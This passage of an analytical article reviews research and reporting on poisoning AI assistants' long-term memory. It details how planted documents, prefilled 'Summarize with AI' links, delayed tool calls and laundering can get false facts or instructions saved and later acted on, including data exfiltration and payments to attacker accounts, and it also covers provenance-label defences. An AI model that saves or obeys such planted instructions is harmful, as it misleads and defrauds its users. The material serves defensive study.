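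In 500 tests, the false memories were about the user's tastes, beliefs or circumstances, for example that the user prefers Pepsi to Coca-Cola or owes $47,000 on credit cards. In the other 200, they were about how an agent should work, for example that the user wants every job offer letter to leave out the clause on liability for protective equipment. The documents came from 15 sources, including news stories, court rulings, computer code and emails.

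### How often the assistants saved the false memory

The researchers tested two common arrangements. In one, the assistant saves memories itself with a tool, as ChatGPT does. In the other, a separate model, the memory manager, reads the exchange afterwards and selects what to save. The manager received the user's question and the assistant's reply but not the document, so the false memory could reach the manager only if the assistant's reply repeated it.

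| Model | Preferences, assistant saves | Working habits, assistant saves | Preferences, manager saves | Working habits, manager saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 75.0% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 13.6% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 54.2% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78.8% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 86.4% | 82.5% |

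The wrapper mattered more for some models than for others. A much cruder attack put the false memory in a fake user review at the end of the document. It planted preferences in the GPT models' memories in only 3% to 4% of tests when the assistant did the saving, but worked in 62% to 79% of tests on Gemini, Kimi and DeepSeek. False working habits were harder to plant than false preferences in nearly every comparison, perhaps partly because the researchers had developed the wrapper using only preferences.

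Claude's low rates come partly from the software around the model. Pulipaka and colleagues imitated how each company presents documents and memories. The GPT version inserts an uploaded document as text without marking where it begins or ends. Claude's version puts the document inside labelled tags, and its instructions warn that stored memories may be malicious. GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when the researchers ran it in the Claude-style and Gemini-style versions. But Claude still resisted most false working habits in the looser versions, so its training probably helps too. The researchers reconstructed some of these set-ups from leaked instructions, and the real products may differ.

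The choice of memory manager also made a large difference. In a smaller comparison of five managers, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite saved the false memory in 64% of tests and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 24%. The main experiment used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the most permissive of the five, so the figures in the last two columns of the table are probably somewhat high. Pulipaka and colleagues conclude that the choice of manager matters more than the choice of assistant, but their figures support this only if we leave out Claude Sonnet 4.6. Averaged over the five managers, the rate was 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ranged from 29% to 57% for the other assistants.

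The researchers also tried the attack on real websites, where it worked in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude and 22 of 25 on Kimi. These results show that the simulation resembles the products. However, the researchers tested only attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the 96% success rate on Claude may not apply to new attacks.

### From a stored memory to a later action

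To measure the later steps, Pulipaka and colleagues asked each model directly to save each false memory. When a model refused, they used another model's wording. Reusing the memories planted by their attacks would have left almost nothing to test for Claude's false working habits, because it had saved so few. They then opened new sessions without the original document. Half were conversations of three to six turns, and half were office tasks for a simulated agent built on OpenClaw. In each half, 100 sessions included a request related to the false memory and 100 did not.

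A separate model chose which stored memories to put into the context. The table gives the range across the six assistants.

| Kind of false memory | Step | Related request | Unrelated request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences and beliefs | Retrieval | 90–95% | 3–8% |
| Preferences and beliefs | Effect, once in the context | 42–85% | 0–6% |
| Working habits | Retrieval | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| Working habits | Effect, once in the context | 60–89% | 6–17% |

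Each model's rate is based on 100 sessions, so many of the rates could be off by eight or ten percentage points. A model also did the scoring, though on the agent tasks it agreed with human judges 97.5% of the time.

A false memory worked best when it looked like useful background for the task. A manager who asked for an offer letter may see nothing wrong with one that lacks the liability clause. The models mostly ignored memories that had little bearing on the request, such as a memory about offer letters when the task was to plan a holiday, even when those memories were in the context.

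### What the 60% to 89% is a share of

Published descriptions of this result are inconsistent. The abstract in the *Hidden in Memory* paper gives the range as a share of successful retrievals. The abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives it as a share of successful injections, meaning all the false memories that got into storage. The paper's introduction describes it in a third way, as a retrieval rate.

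The paper's definition of the measure, the note to its results table and its reported rates all support "successful retrievals". On unrelated agent tasks, Gemini retrieved the false memory 13% of the time, but the effect rate was 17%. A memory can affect the model only if it is in the context, so a rate that counted all stored memories could not be higher than the retrieval rate. Neither abstract mentions that the range covers only related requests.

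Counting all stored memories, rather than only those retrieved, makes little difference for related requests because retrieval nearly always succeeded. Claude's rate falls from 60% to 56% (0.94 × 0.60). For unrelated requests, Gemini's rate falls from 17% to about 2% (0.13 × 0.17).

Reading the range as the chance that an attack succeeds would be a larger mistake, because neither version includes the attacks that fail at the writing step. Claude saved only 6.5% of the false working habits, so the chance that an attack on it succeeds at every step is roughly 0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60, or 3.7%, about a sixteenth of the 60% figure.

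Pulipaka and colleagues also tested the whole attack chain, using memories left by real attacks. On related requests, the attack succeeded in 41% to 74% of tests for preferences and 3% to 66% for working habits, depending on the model. On unrelated requests, the rate never exceeded 5%. These figures are the best measure of the danger. For GPT-5.4, multiplying the three separate rates for working habits gives 79%, higher than any model reached in the full test. Perhaps memories saved on direct request are a little easier to retrieve or follow than those left by an attack.

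### Why some agents are easier to poison

To explain how such text gets stored, Dash and colleagues link the four ways of writing to memory with nine weaknesses in models, instructions and software. The table lists the main ones.

| How text enters memory | Main weaknesses | Example of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Something tells the agent to remember it | The model does not reliably separate instructions from information | A web page asks the agent to remember that the user skips two-step login |
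| The agent has a standing policy of saving what is relevant | The policy is vague, and the model loses track of who supplied what | A guide to the office network names a false login page as the usual one |
| The software condenses a long conversation | The summary ignores sources, and a long enough document can trigger it | A document makes the same false claim several times in different words |
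| The agent turns a finished task into a procedure | Nothing checks the new procedure, and each run without an error strengthens it | A record of an earlier job includes a download from the attacker's site |

Apart from the weaknesses in the table, the software usually has no check between the decision to save something and the saving itself.

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 test cases covering six kinds of attack. They used it to compare Hermes, which loads its notes automatically, with OpenClaw, which has to search for them. Hermes also condenses its memory at only 2,200 characters, a limit that a hostile document can easily reach. For each of the five attacks that apply to both agents, we multiplied the rate at which it was written to memory by the rate at which it later took effect. The results average 44% for Hermes and 5% for OpenClaw.

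Attacks that were saved to memory more often did not always cause harm more often. In one attack, the planted text included an instruction to save it after the user said something like "yes". OpenClaw saved it in 68% of tests but acted on it in only 14% of those. It saved plain commands to remember something in only 18% of tests, but followed 44% of the ones it saved. The two attacks therefore succeeded about equally often, in 9% and 8% of all attempts.

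Dash and colleagues conclude that agents which write and retrieve memories more readily are easier to exploit. This is plausible, but they tested only two agents on one model. The agents differ in several ways, so the comparison can't separate the effect of frequent writing from that of automatic loading. Changing only how OpenClaw loads notes, to match Hermes, would test the effect of automatic loading. For email, Slack and web pages, the researchers pasted the hostile text into the prompt, labelled it as outside data and told the agent not to trust it. An agent in real use would fetch the text with a tool and might get no such warning.

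### Comparing memory systems

Two other studies varied the memory system but kept the attack much the same. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested an attack they call GhostWriter on office assistants that watch an inbox. The attacker sends an email or a calendar invitation, which the agent processes without the user opening it. One email says a colleague has a new address, and the agent later sends the colleague's mail there. Yang and colleagues, who built MemoryDojo, added hostile text to the result of a single tool call and tracked it through a long series of ordinary tasks.

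The designs of the four studies differ too much for a direct comparison of their headline rates.

| Study | What carries the false text | Later requests | Memory set-ups | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues | A document the user asks about | Half related to it, half unrelated | Assistant or manager saves | 6 |
| Dash and colleagues | A document, message, web page or tool result | Related | OpenClaw and Hermes | 1 |
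| Torres and colleagues | An email or calendar invitation | Chosen by the attacker in advance | 5 systems | 4 |
| Yang and colleagues | The result of a tool call | Whatever task comes next | 5 systems | 4 |

In GhostWriter, Torres and colleagues report that agents stored the hostile text about 98% of the time and that it changed their behaviour about 60% of the time. In MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues found that untuned text had an effect in only 8% to 21% of later tasks. Much of this gap comes from the choice of later tasks. GhostWriter's text was written for a particular request, such as sending an email to a client, and the researchers then tested the agents with that request. Many of the later tasks in MemoryDojo gave the planted text little opportunity to affect what the agent did.

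Based on the figures in *Hidden in Memory*, once GPT-5.5 had stored a false working habit, the chance of harm was about 76% for a related task (0.96 × 0.79) and 1.7% for an unrelated one (0.13 × 0.13). If one task in ten were related, the average chance of harm would be about 9%.

The 98% figure arose because the agents in the GhostWriter tests passed every incoming message to their memory software, and most of the systems kept it more or less whole. The exceptions were Mem0, which extracts facts, and ExpeL, which records how the agent carried out earlier tasks. In MemoryDojo, Mem0 stored some form of the untuned text in 61% of runs, compared with 98% or 99% for the other four systems. Both studies suggest that rewriting a message into short facts sometimes removes the attack.

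ExpeL had the lowest rates of harm in the GhostWriter tests, between 28% and 63% depending on the model. Torres and colleagues think this is because it treats memories as examples of past work and not as established facts. But ExpeL obeyed a standard prompt injection 92% of the time, whereas most of the other agents almost never did.

Differences between models need similar care. GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash were the most vulnerable to GhostWriter, and Llama 3.1 8B was the least. But Llama combined with the MemoryOS system often failed at the user's request too, because it asked for more information or called the wrong tool, so some attacks may have failed only because the agent couldn't carry them out. Each combination of system and model faced only 16 scenarios, repeated five times, so a few well-chosen wordings could shift its measured vulnerability considerably.

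In MemoryDojo, the ranking of the systems changed with the conditions. When the memory started empty and all the tasks were of one kind, Letta followed tuned text in a larger share of later tasks than any other system. Its rate was about 15% when four kinds of task were mixed, and zero when the memory already held some fifty ordinary conversations. In that last condition, Memora was the most vulnerable system, following the planted text in only 5% of later tasks but at least once in 45% of runs.

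### Why a test of one session misses the damage

Many security tests for agents, including AgentDojo, show the agent a hostile document and check whether it misbehaves before the session ends. In MemoryDojo, the software writes to memory only after the session ends, so such a test would stop before the false memory existed. Even when an agent saves the memory at once, it may do nothing wrong during the test. For example, an assistant that saves a false new address for a colleague and replies politely would pass, but its next email to that colleague would go to the attacker.

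Yang and colleagues measured the immediate and delayed effects, first with ordinary hostile text and then with text tuned to cause harm in later sessions.

| Memory system | Same session, untuned | Later tasks, untuned | Same session, tuned | Later tasks, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 25.3% | 21.0% | 19.4% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 23.1% | 7.8% | 4.3% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 24.2% | 15.3% | 25.8% | 46.3% |
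| Mem0 | 21.0% | 7.9% | 9.7% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 23.1% | 20.4% | 24.7% | 29.8% |

With untuned text, all five systems were more likely to misbehave in the session where the agent read it than in any one later task, but with tuned text they were more likely to misbehave later. In three systems, tuning also made the agent less likely to obey immediately. A developer who tested Graphiti for only one session would see the attack's success rate fall from 23% to 4% and might conclude that the tuned text was safer, although it did slightly more harm in later tasks.

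The attack also has many chances to succeed. With Mem0, the tuned text worked immediately in 9.7% of runs, but in 39.8% of runs the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later task.

An agent that acts on a false memory may save a record of what it did, which creates a second copy. Deleting the original note might then not remove the false memory. With Letta, these later copies were present in 23% of the tasks where the untuned text was retrieved, and in 54% after tuning. Several records that agree can also make a false instruction look like established practice.

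A better test would let the agent read the document, end the session so that the software can write to memory, and then open new sessions without the document. These sessions should include both related and unrelated requests, and the same requests should go to an agent that never saw the hostile text, to check whether it makes the same mistakes anyway. MPBench covers part of this with a memory inspection after the first session and one related question in a second. One question may not be enough, since in MemoryDojo's mixed runs of up to 60 sessions, Letta followed the planted text about as often more than 30 sessions after reading it as in the first ten.

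## Companies and users who write to assistants' memories

Researchers carried out all the memory attacks described so far, but in February 2026 Microsoft reported that ordinary companies were trying something similar on the public. Their websites had a "Summarize with AI" button that opened the visitor's own assistant with a prewritten request to summarize the page and to remember the company, for instance as a trusted source. Microsoft found 50 such requests from 31 companies. It did not measure how many assistants saved the memory or changed a recommendation because of it.

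### What happens after the click

Most major assistants accept links that contain a prewritten prompt. The prompt is at the end of the web address, and the assistant's website copies it into the message box when someone opens the link. People can use these links to share helpful prompts. Microsoft lists the link formats for Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok.

Microsoft demonstrated the technique on an invented website called ProductivityHub. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes screenshots of the demonstration, in which the full request was visible in the message box but the assistant had already started to answer. Visitors could have seen the request earlier by holding the pointer over the button, but few people check a link that offers them a summary.

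The text from a button arrives as the user's own message, so it has the user's authority, unlike a hostile passage in a document. One of Copilot's protections separates users' instructions from outside content, but that alone would not catch a company's words in the user's message. Asking an assistant to remember a favourite website is also a normal request.

The assistant's software can detect that the text came from a link. It could fill in the message box and wait for the user to press send, or it could refuse to save memories requested through a link. The second rule would inconvenience few people, because anyone who wants the memory can type the request.

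In the demonstration, the assistant saved an entry dated 29 January 2026 that recorded ProductivityHub as the user's preferred source of productivity advice. The entry is hard to spot later because it presents the website's claim about itself as the user's preference. Microsoft's picture of Copilot's memory settings includes the sample entry "User thinks Microsoft is the best company", and a reader can't tell from the wording whether the user ever said so.

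### What Microsoft counted

Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days. They reported "over 50 unique prompts" in their summary and 50 in their detailed account. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance, legal services and recipe sites. One company was a security vendor, and one prompt promoted a web address that people could easily confuse with a well-known site's.

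The count covers different prompts, so one that appeared in a single email counts the same as one that appeared in a million. Microsoft gives no figure for the emails or the clicks. It offers customers a search that finds employees who clicked such links, so some organisations could count their own employees' clicks.

The count also includes only companies whose website buttons turned up in emails, so the true number was probably higher than 31. But the sample can't measure what share of websites use such buttons, and Microsoft's conclusion that the technique is "already widespread" rests more on the variety of the cases than on their number.

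The searches Microsoft published for its customers look for links to assistants with words such as "remember", "trusted" or "cite" in them. They would miss a prompt that used other words, and they would flag a legitimate one that asked for a summary and told the assistant to cite its sources. Microsoft reports that every prompt it found contained an instruction of this kind. If its researchers used similar searches, that finding was largely inevitable.

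Much of the similarity between companies probably comes from their use of the same tools. Microsoft traced the buttons to free tools, including a package called CiteMET, whose promoters advertise it as a "growth hack" for getting a website into AI memory. A company can add the buttons by installing a plugin. Some managers may have added them to improve their company's visibility in AI answers without knowing exactly what instructions the buttons sent to visitors' assistants.

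To profit from a button, a company needs several further steps to succeed.

| Step | What Microsoft reported |
|---|---|
| A company prepares a link that asks for a memory | 50 different prompts from 31 companies |
| A visitor clicks it | No figure |
| The assistant saves the memory | One demonstration with an invented website; results varied between assistants and over time |
| The memory comes back in a later conversation | No figure |
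| The assistant recommends the company because of it | Invented examples only |

In the best known of the invented examples, a finance director clicks a button on a blog, asks an assistant weeks later to compare cloud providers, and then signs a contract worth millions. Microsoft then says "this isn't a thought experiment". The attempts to plant memories did happen, but Microsoft names no real company that signed such a contract.

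### From attempts to successes in the press

Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* (2026) reported the numbers correctly. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, misreported the 50 prompts as "over 50 companies", when the correct number of companies is 31. The entry also classifies the case as having caused harm, on the grounds that Microsoft tracked real attempts. But the attempts may have failed, and Microsoft did not check the memories of the people who clicked.

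Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Thwarts AI Prompt Injection Attacks Aimed To Manipulate AI Engines* (2026) said the technique "worked" against Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude and others, whereas Microsoft had described attempts aimed at those assistants. Microsoft added that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in Copilot.

Laboratory results don't establish how well memory-writing buttons work, because the false memories that Pulipaka and colleagues tested arrived through documents and were written for the test. A button's instruction has the advantage of carrying the user's authority, but "trusted source" is a vague label, and an assistant might save it and still recommend a competitor.

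A direct test would be fairly easy. Researchers could open fresh accounts on each assistant, click the real buttons in half of them, inspect the saved memories, and later ask all the accounts for recommendations. They would need many answers, because one favourable answer after a click doesn't show that the click caused it. Search Engine Journal's *Microsoft*, an article about the buttons, cites a report by the marketing research company SparkToro that AI brand recommendations vary across nearly every query. Suppose an assistant names a company in 10% of answers without the memory and 15% with it. The researchers would need about 680 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

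A five-point increase would be worth a lot to a company and almost impossible for one user to notice. Microsoft advises users to ask the assistant why it recommends something and to request references. This may expose a crude instruction, but if the memory describes a website as a good source of citations, the assistant may take its references from that website.

Users can also inspect their saved memories, delete any they don't recognise, and clear the memory after clicking a suspicious link. Microsoft also warns that an assistant that trusts a website may trust the comments and forum posts on it. This is plausible, since a memory about a whole site doesn't distinguish what its editors write from what its visitors post, but Microsoft reports no test of it.

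### Earlier demonstrations on ChatGPT and Gemini

The weakness was already known in May 2024, when the security researcher Johann Rehberger told OpenAI that a web page could plant false memories in ChatGPT. OpenAI closed the report as a matter of model safety, not security. In June he sent a more alarming demonstration, which he describes in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. A hostile page planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory. In every later conversation, the instruction made ChatGPT's Mac app load an invisible image from the attacker's server and put the user's messages in the image's address, so the server received a copy of whatever the user typed.

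OpenAI had known since April 2023 that images could leak data in this way. It added a check to the website that December. But the check ran in the user's app, not on OpenAI's servers, and the new Mac app lacked it. OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September 2024. The fix stopped data from leaking this way, but a web page could still plant memories.

Gemini was harder to attack because it generally didn't use its memory tool while processing untrusted material. In late 2024, Rehberger avoided this restriction by delaying the use of the tool until the user's next reply, as he explained the following February in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*. A document instructed Gemini to save false details if the user replied with a word such as "yes". Gemini's summary of the document ended with an offer to say more about the subject. When the user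 accepted, Gemini saved the details as if the user had asked it to. Dash and colleagues later tested the same kind of attack on OpenClaw.

Google judged both the likelihood and the impact to be low. Gemini displayed a notice when it saved a memory, with a link to the full list of memories, so an attentive user could have caught the change. Rehberger reports no fix, though Google left open the possibility of one. Techzine reports that Google had earlier restricted the links Gemini could display, which stopped a known way of leaking data, but had then done nothing more about delayed instructions.

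Both companies therefore concentrated on stopping the leaks, which was reasonable because a leak of every conversation does more damage than a false entry about someone's age. But a business that wants an assistant to recommend it only needs to plant an entry in memory, without stealing any data. In 2026, Pulipaka and colleagues could still plant memories through documents on ChatGPT's real website.

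Rehberger recommended that assistants ask the user before saving any new memory. If the request showed the memory's exact text, users could also see what the companies' buttons would add. But if these requests appeared several times a day, many users would approve them without reading.

### Importing memories from another assistant

Some users deliberately fill an assistant's memory with text that another assistant wrote. Someone who has used ChatGPT for two years may not want to explain their job and habits again to Claude or Gemini, both of which now offer an import tool. Anthropic made Claude's tool available to free users on 2 March 2026, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Adds Free Memory Feature and Import Tool to Lure ChatGPT Users* (2026).

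Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* describes a three-step procedure. First, the user copies a prompt from Anthropic into their old assistant, which lists everything it has stored about them. The user then pastes the list into a box in Claude's settings and clicks "Add to memory", and Claude saves the key information as separate entries. Finally, the user can read the entries in the memory panel or ask Claude in a new conversation what it has learned.

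Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* describes a similar exchange of prompts and pasted text. Users can also upload their entire chat history to Gemini as a compressed file of up to 5 GB, with a limit of five files a day. Android Authority notes that the services aren't directly connected, so users have to transfer everything themselves.

| | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| What the user supplies | A pasted list of memories | A pasted list, a file of past chats, or both |
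| What the software does with a pasted list | Extracts key information and saves separate entries | Starts a new chat with the content and uses it in later ones |
| What the user can review | Each entry, in the memory panel | The imported chats, which carry an icon |
| How to undo it | Change or remove entries | Delete one imported chat or a whole file of them |
| Checks on truth or origin that the help page describes | None | None |

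Either company may run checks that its help page doesn't mention, such as a filter for hostile text. But the most important check, whether a memory is true, would be hard for both. Only the user knows whether they really prefer short answers, for example, and Claude can't see the ChatGPT conversation that the memory came from.

With Anthropic's prompt, the user asks the old assistant for the content of each memory and, where available, the date it was saved, but not where the memory came from. Suppose the user had clicked a button that made the old assistant save a certain website as their favourite source. The website would appear in the exported list like any other preference, and the user would paste it into Claude themselves. Any record of the click would stay with the old assistant, and deleting the memory there later would not remove the copy in Claude.

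The prompt also asks for any standing instructions about how to respond, in the user's own words where possible. An honest user needs these to make the new assistant behave like the old one. False instructions could also do more damage than any other false entry, because they can affect every answer. Claude may leave some of them out, since Anthropic warns that imports are experimental and that Claude focuses on work and may not keep unrelated personal details. Anthropic doesn't present this selection as a safeguard, and Claude would be more likely to keep a false working habit than a false hobby.

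The user has a much better chance of spotting trouble here than with a button, because the whole list is on the screen in ordinary language. The user can also delete a line before pasting. Yet Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* describes an import "in under a minute", which isn't long enough to read two hundred entries. If the theatre's manager moved the agent's notes this way, a line with the timber merchant's false account number would look as ordinary as the lines around it.

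A whole chat history is harder still to review. Few users will reread two years of conversations, which will include some web pages and documents they pasted in for a summary. Google explains how to delete the imported chats but doesn't say whether deleting them also removes what Gemini has learned from them. In April 2026, its help page listed the import tools as unavailable in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, though Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* announces them for the UK.

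The new assistant could sort the list before it saves anything. Most entries are harmless even if they are wrong. A few name a company to prefer, an account to pay or a rule to follow, and the assistant could ask the user to confirm each of those.

Someone has to start an import, but other sources feed an assistant's memory continuously. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that, depending on the plan and region, ChatGPT can draw remembered details from past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Anyone who knows a person's address can email them, so a connected inbox contains text from strangers. Users can review, change or remove what ChatGPT remembers, but they may have no reason to look.

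### Criminal use

Microsoft found no hackers or scammers behind the prompts it collected. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers were counting attempts to plant memories "for promotional purposes". A criminal's attempt to make an assistant remember a false bank account would not have been counted, and a prompt without the usual promotional words might have been missed.

In August 2026 TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* described a hypothetical fraud outlined by the security company Forcepoint. Hidden text on a web page names a travel firm as the official contact for emergency bookings. An assistant stores this as a fact, and a month later, when the user's flight is cancelled, it sends the user to that firm. Forcepoint points to demonstrations against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot, but researchers, not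 fraudsters, carried these out.

David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at Conscia, told O'Flaherty in November 2026 that attackers were not yet using memory poisoning widely and that the known cases came mainly from researchers. This is the most recent assessment, but it is one specialist's judgement rather than a count of cases.

Criminals might hold back from planting memories because the payoff is slow and uncertain. A fraudster has to wait for the user to ask the right question and may never learn whether the assistant gave the wrong answer, whereas a fake invoice sent to the same person can bring in money that afternoon. Planting memories would become more attractive as more assistants can pay bills without asking, because a false account number in memory could then work without deceiving a person.

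Criminal use could also be happening unnoticed. A victim who calls a fraudulent travel firm would probably report the firm, not the assistant that suggested it. The police would need to examine the assistant's memory to find out why it suggested the firm, and even then the planted entry might look like something the victim had once said.

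## Checking where information came from

A planted memory can look like something the user once said because memories are seldom stored with a record of who supplied them. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, proposes that software label each memory with its source when saving it, and use that label to determine which actions the memory can authorise. No attack got past this rule in Louck's main tests. But the rule depends on the labels being correct, and a correctly labelled memory can still be false.

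### How untrusted text gains authority

In Louck's example, an agent doing research reads an instruction on a web page to send the customer list to a certain address whenever someone mentions backups. The agent saves the instruction in its own words. Weeks later its user asks about backups, and the agent finds what looks like one of its own notes and sends the list. Louck calls this *laundering*, meaning any change that hides a record's untrusted origin but keeps its effect.

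Passing text through a trusted tool can hide where it came from, as summarising can. If the theatre's agent copies the false account number into its accounting software and later reads it back, the number seems to come from the accounts. An attacker can also plant several records that agree, so that a claim appears to have independent support.

Some defences check a record's wording, and others trace the record back to those it came from. Louck argues that laundering can defeat both, because rewriting a text changes its wording and can break the link to its source records.

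### What the label permits

Under Louck's rule, a monitor (ordinary software outside the model) labels each piece of text by the channel it arrived through. Records from the owner or a trusted tool can authorise an action, while the agent's own notes can only inform it. Text from anyone else can't authorise anything, though the agent may still mention it and say where it came from. A record made from several sources takes the least trusted of their labels, and so does a tool's output.

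Before a payment, a change of settings or any other action with real consequences, the monitor picks out the value that matters for security, such as the account to pay. It allows the action if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. No untrusted record supplied the value.
2. At least two independent trusted sources confirm it.
3. The owner has just approved this exact action.

Sources count as independent only if they have separate identities, belong to separate organisations or domains, and don't draw on the same data. The owner's approval covers a single payment of a specific amount to a specific account, so changing the account afterwards cancels the approval.

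### A note with two sources

Suppose the theatre's owner tells the agent to pay the timber merchant's bills on the day they arrive. That afternoon a stranger emails to say that the merchant has a new account ending in 7731. The memory software merges the two into one note to pay the merchant's bills on arrival, into the account ending in 7731.

The table shows what the software would let the agent do later. A model might still notice a problem by itself.

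| Later action | No source labels | Louck's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the owner about the new account | Allowed | Allowed, with the source shown |
| Pay a bill into the account ending in 7731 | Allowed | Blocked, unless two independent trusted sources confirm the account or the owner approves the payment |
| Pay into that account after another stranger repeats the number | Allowed | Still blocked |
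| Pay into the old account, when the owner asks for a payment and the accounts system supplies the number | Allowed | Allowed, because the number does not come from the note |
| Pay a new bill with only the note as authority | Allowed | Blocked until the owner approves |

Without labels, the merged note can authorise everything the owner could. Under Louck's rule it can't authorise any payment.

The last row shows a drawback. The owner did ask the agent to pay bills on arrival, but that instruction lost its authority when the software merged it with a stranger's text. Saving the two as separate notes would preserve the instruction's authority. Louck leaves labelling each value within a record to future work.

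### What Louck proved

Louck wrote a small formal model of saving, retrieving and acting on records, and used a program to check every state the model could reach. The model has three slots for records, at most two sessions and a threshold of two confirming sources. Louck's rule held in all 3,270 states. When records were not labelled at the time of saving, the program found a way for an untrusted record to authorise an action. It found the same failure in defences that rely on wording or on a trail that can be broken.

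A single failing sequence doesn't show how often such defences fail in practice. The formal model also lets an attacker's text change form freely, whereas a real summary may leave a suspicious phrase intact. Louck extended the result to memories of any size with an argument that the program checked only in part, and a fully machine-checked proof remains to be done.

The proof assumes that the attacker can't forge a label, break the cryptography or control the channel for the owner's approvals. These conditions are hard to meet. The impostor who took over Ash needed only the display name "Chris" and a new private channel. If a monitor had identified people by display name, it would have given the impostor's messages the owner's label, and the rule would have offered no protection.

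Trusted sources can also become corrupt. Louck simulated this with a threshold of two sources. No attacks succeeded with one corrupt source, but 67% succeeded with two independent ones. When two corrupt sources shared an origin, 67% of attacks still succeeded if the monitor counted them separately, but none did if it counted them as one. Raising the threshold to three stopped the attacks that used two corrupt sources.

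### Test results

Louck tested the rule on eight models from six companies and compared it with reconstructions of other defences. The attack columns show how often the agent carried out the attacker's action.

| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack | Confirmed honest actions allowed | Unconfirmed honest actions allowed automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
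| Judging the wording | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Following the trail | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Separating instructions from data within one session | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Louck's rule | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The zeros for Louck's rule follow largely from its design. The test supplied correct labels, and the monitor blocks every unconfirmed value from an untrusted source, whatever the model outputs. The results therefore show that the software applies the rule properly, but not how well it would work with wrong labels.

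The comparison also puts the separation defence at a disadvantage. Louck modelled this defence on the CaMeL and FIDES systems and assumed that such systems treat everything in memory as clean, so the reconstruction performed exactly like no defence. A developer could instead have them treat stored notes as untrusted. Promptfoo's *Long-Term Memory Authority Laundering*, a catalogue entry on the attack, documents no independent reproduction of the results.

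A test with the memory system Mem0 is more informative, because Mem0 rewrites what it stores. The attack succeeded in 50% of runs without a defence and in none of 96 runs with the rule. Louck also reproduced four published attacks. Together they succeeded 38.2% of the time against an undefended agent and in none of 1,152 runs with the rule.

Tuning a wording-based judge did not produce a comparable result. Louck had a model score records from 0 to 100 for malice and varied the cut-off at which the software blocked an action. The strictest cut-off blocked every attack and every honest action. A cut-off of 20 let through 18.5% of laundered attacks and 85.2% of honest actions. Among the cut-offs tested, the strictest one that let through every honest action also let through 25.9% of the attacks.

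The rule takes about a millionth of a second to apply, while a model takes about two seconds to judge a record. Its main drawback is that it interrupts the owner, who has to approve a payment if, for example, the supplier's bank details arrive only by email. Letting trusted sources confirm a value reduces these interruptions, and removing that option cut the share of tasks completed from 96% to 77%. Louck doesn't know how often two independent sources would be available in ordinary work, so the number of interruptions is hard to predict.

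### What a digital signature proves

The monitor has to identify which channel a message really came through, and a digital signature can help. The signer has a secret private key and a matching public key that anyone can have. Software calculates a hash of the message and uses the private key to turn it into a signature. The recipient's software then uses the public key to check that the signature matches the message, and the check fails if anyone has changed even one digit.

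A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this exact text, but that person may have stolen the key. The signature also doesn't show that the signer wrote the text or meant well, or that the text is true.

| What happens | Signature check | Is the account number right? |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger changes the number on the merchant's signed bill | Fails | No |
| A stranger signs their own false list | Passes, for the stranger's key | No |
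| The merchant mistypes the number and signs the bill | Passes, for the merchant's key | No |
| The owner believes a forged bill and forwards it in a signed email | Passes, for the owner's key | No |

In the newsroom, a signature check would have exposed the forged board papers if the operators had given the agent the public key of whoever was really in charge. The check would not have helped if that person had believed the papers and passed them on.

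An owner who forwards a forgery in good faith is a problem for Louck's rule too, because a monitor that labels text only by channel would give the forgery the owner's authority. Companies exploit the same weakness with "Summarize with AI" buttons, which make the company's request arrive as the user's own message. The software could reduce the danger by treating forwarded, pasted and prefilled text as untrusted, even when it arrives through the owner's account.

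The owner might also read about the new account in one of the agent's answers and approve the payment. The rule would allow this because it doesn't stop untrusted text from influencing what the agent tells people. An approval screen would be more useful if it showed that the account number came from a stranger's email and differed from the one in the accounts.

Software can protect its own labels in a similar way. *MemSentry* (2026) describes a defence called SMSR that tags records with an HMAC, a code that only someone with a secret key can produce. But *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists cryptographic proof of a memory's origin as an open problem.

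### Screening records

Screening software examines the contents of records, and sometimes their sources, and tries to remove harmful records. Unlike Louck's rule, it can classify a record wrongly even when the source is known.

Torres and colleagues, who developed the GhostWriter attack, also built a defence called AM-Sentry. A model scores each possible memory before the software saves it, and another check can remove suspicious memories at retrieval. The middle of its three settings calculates a danger score:

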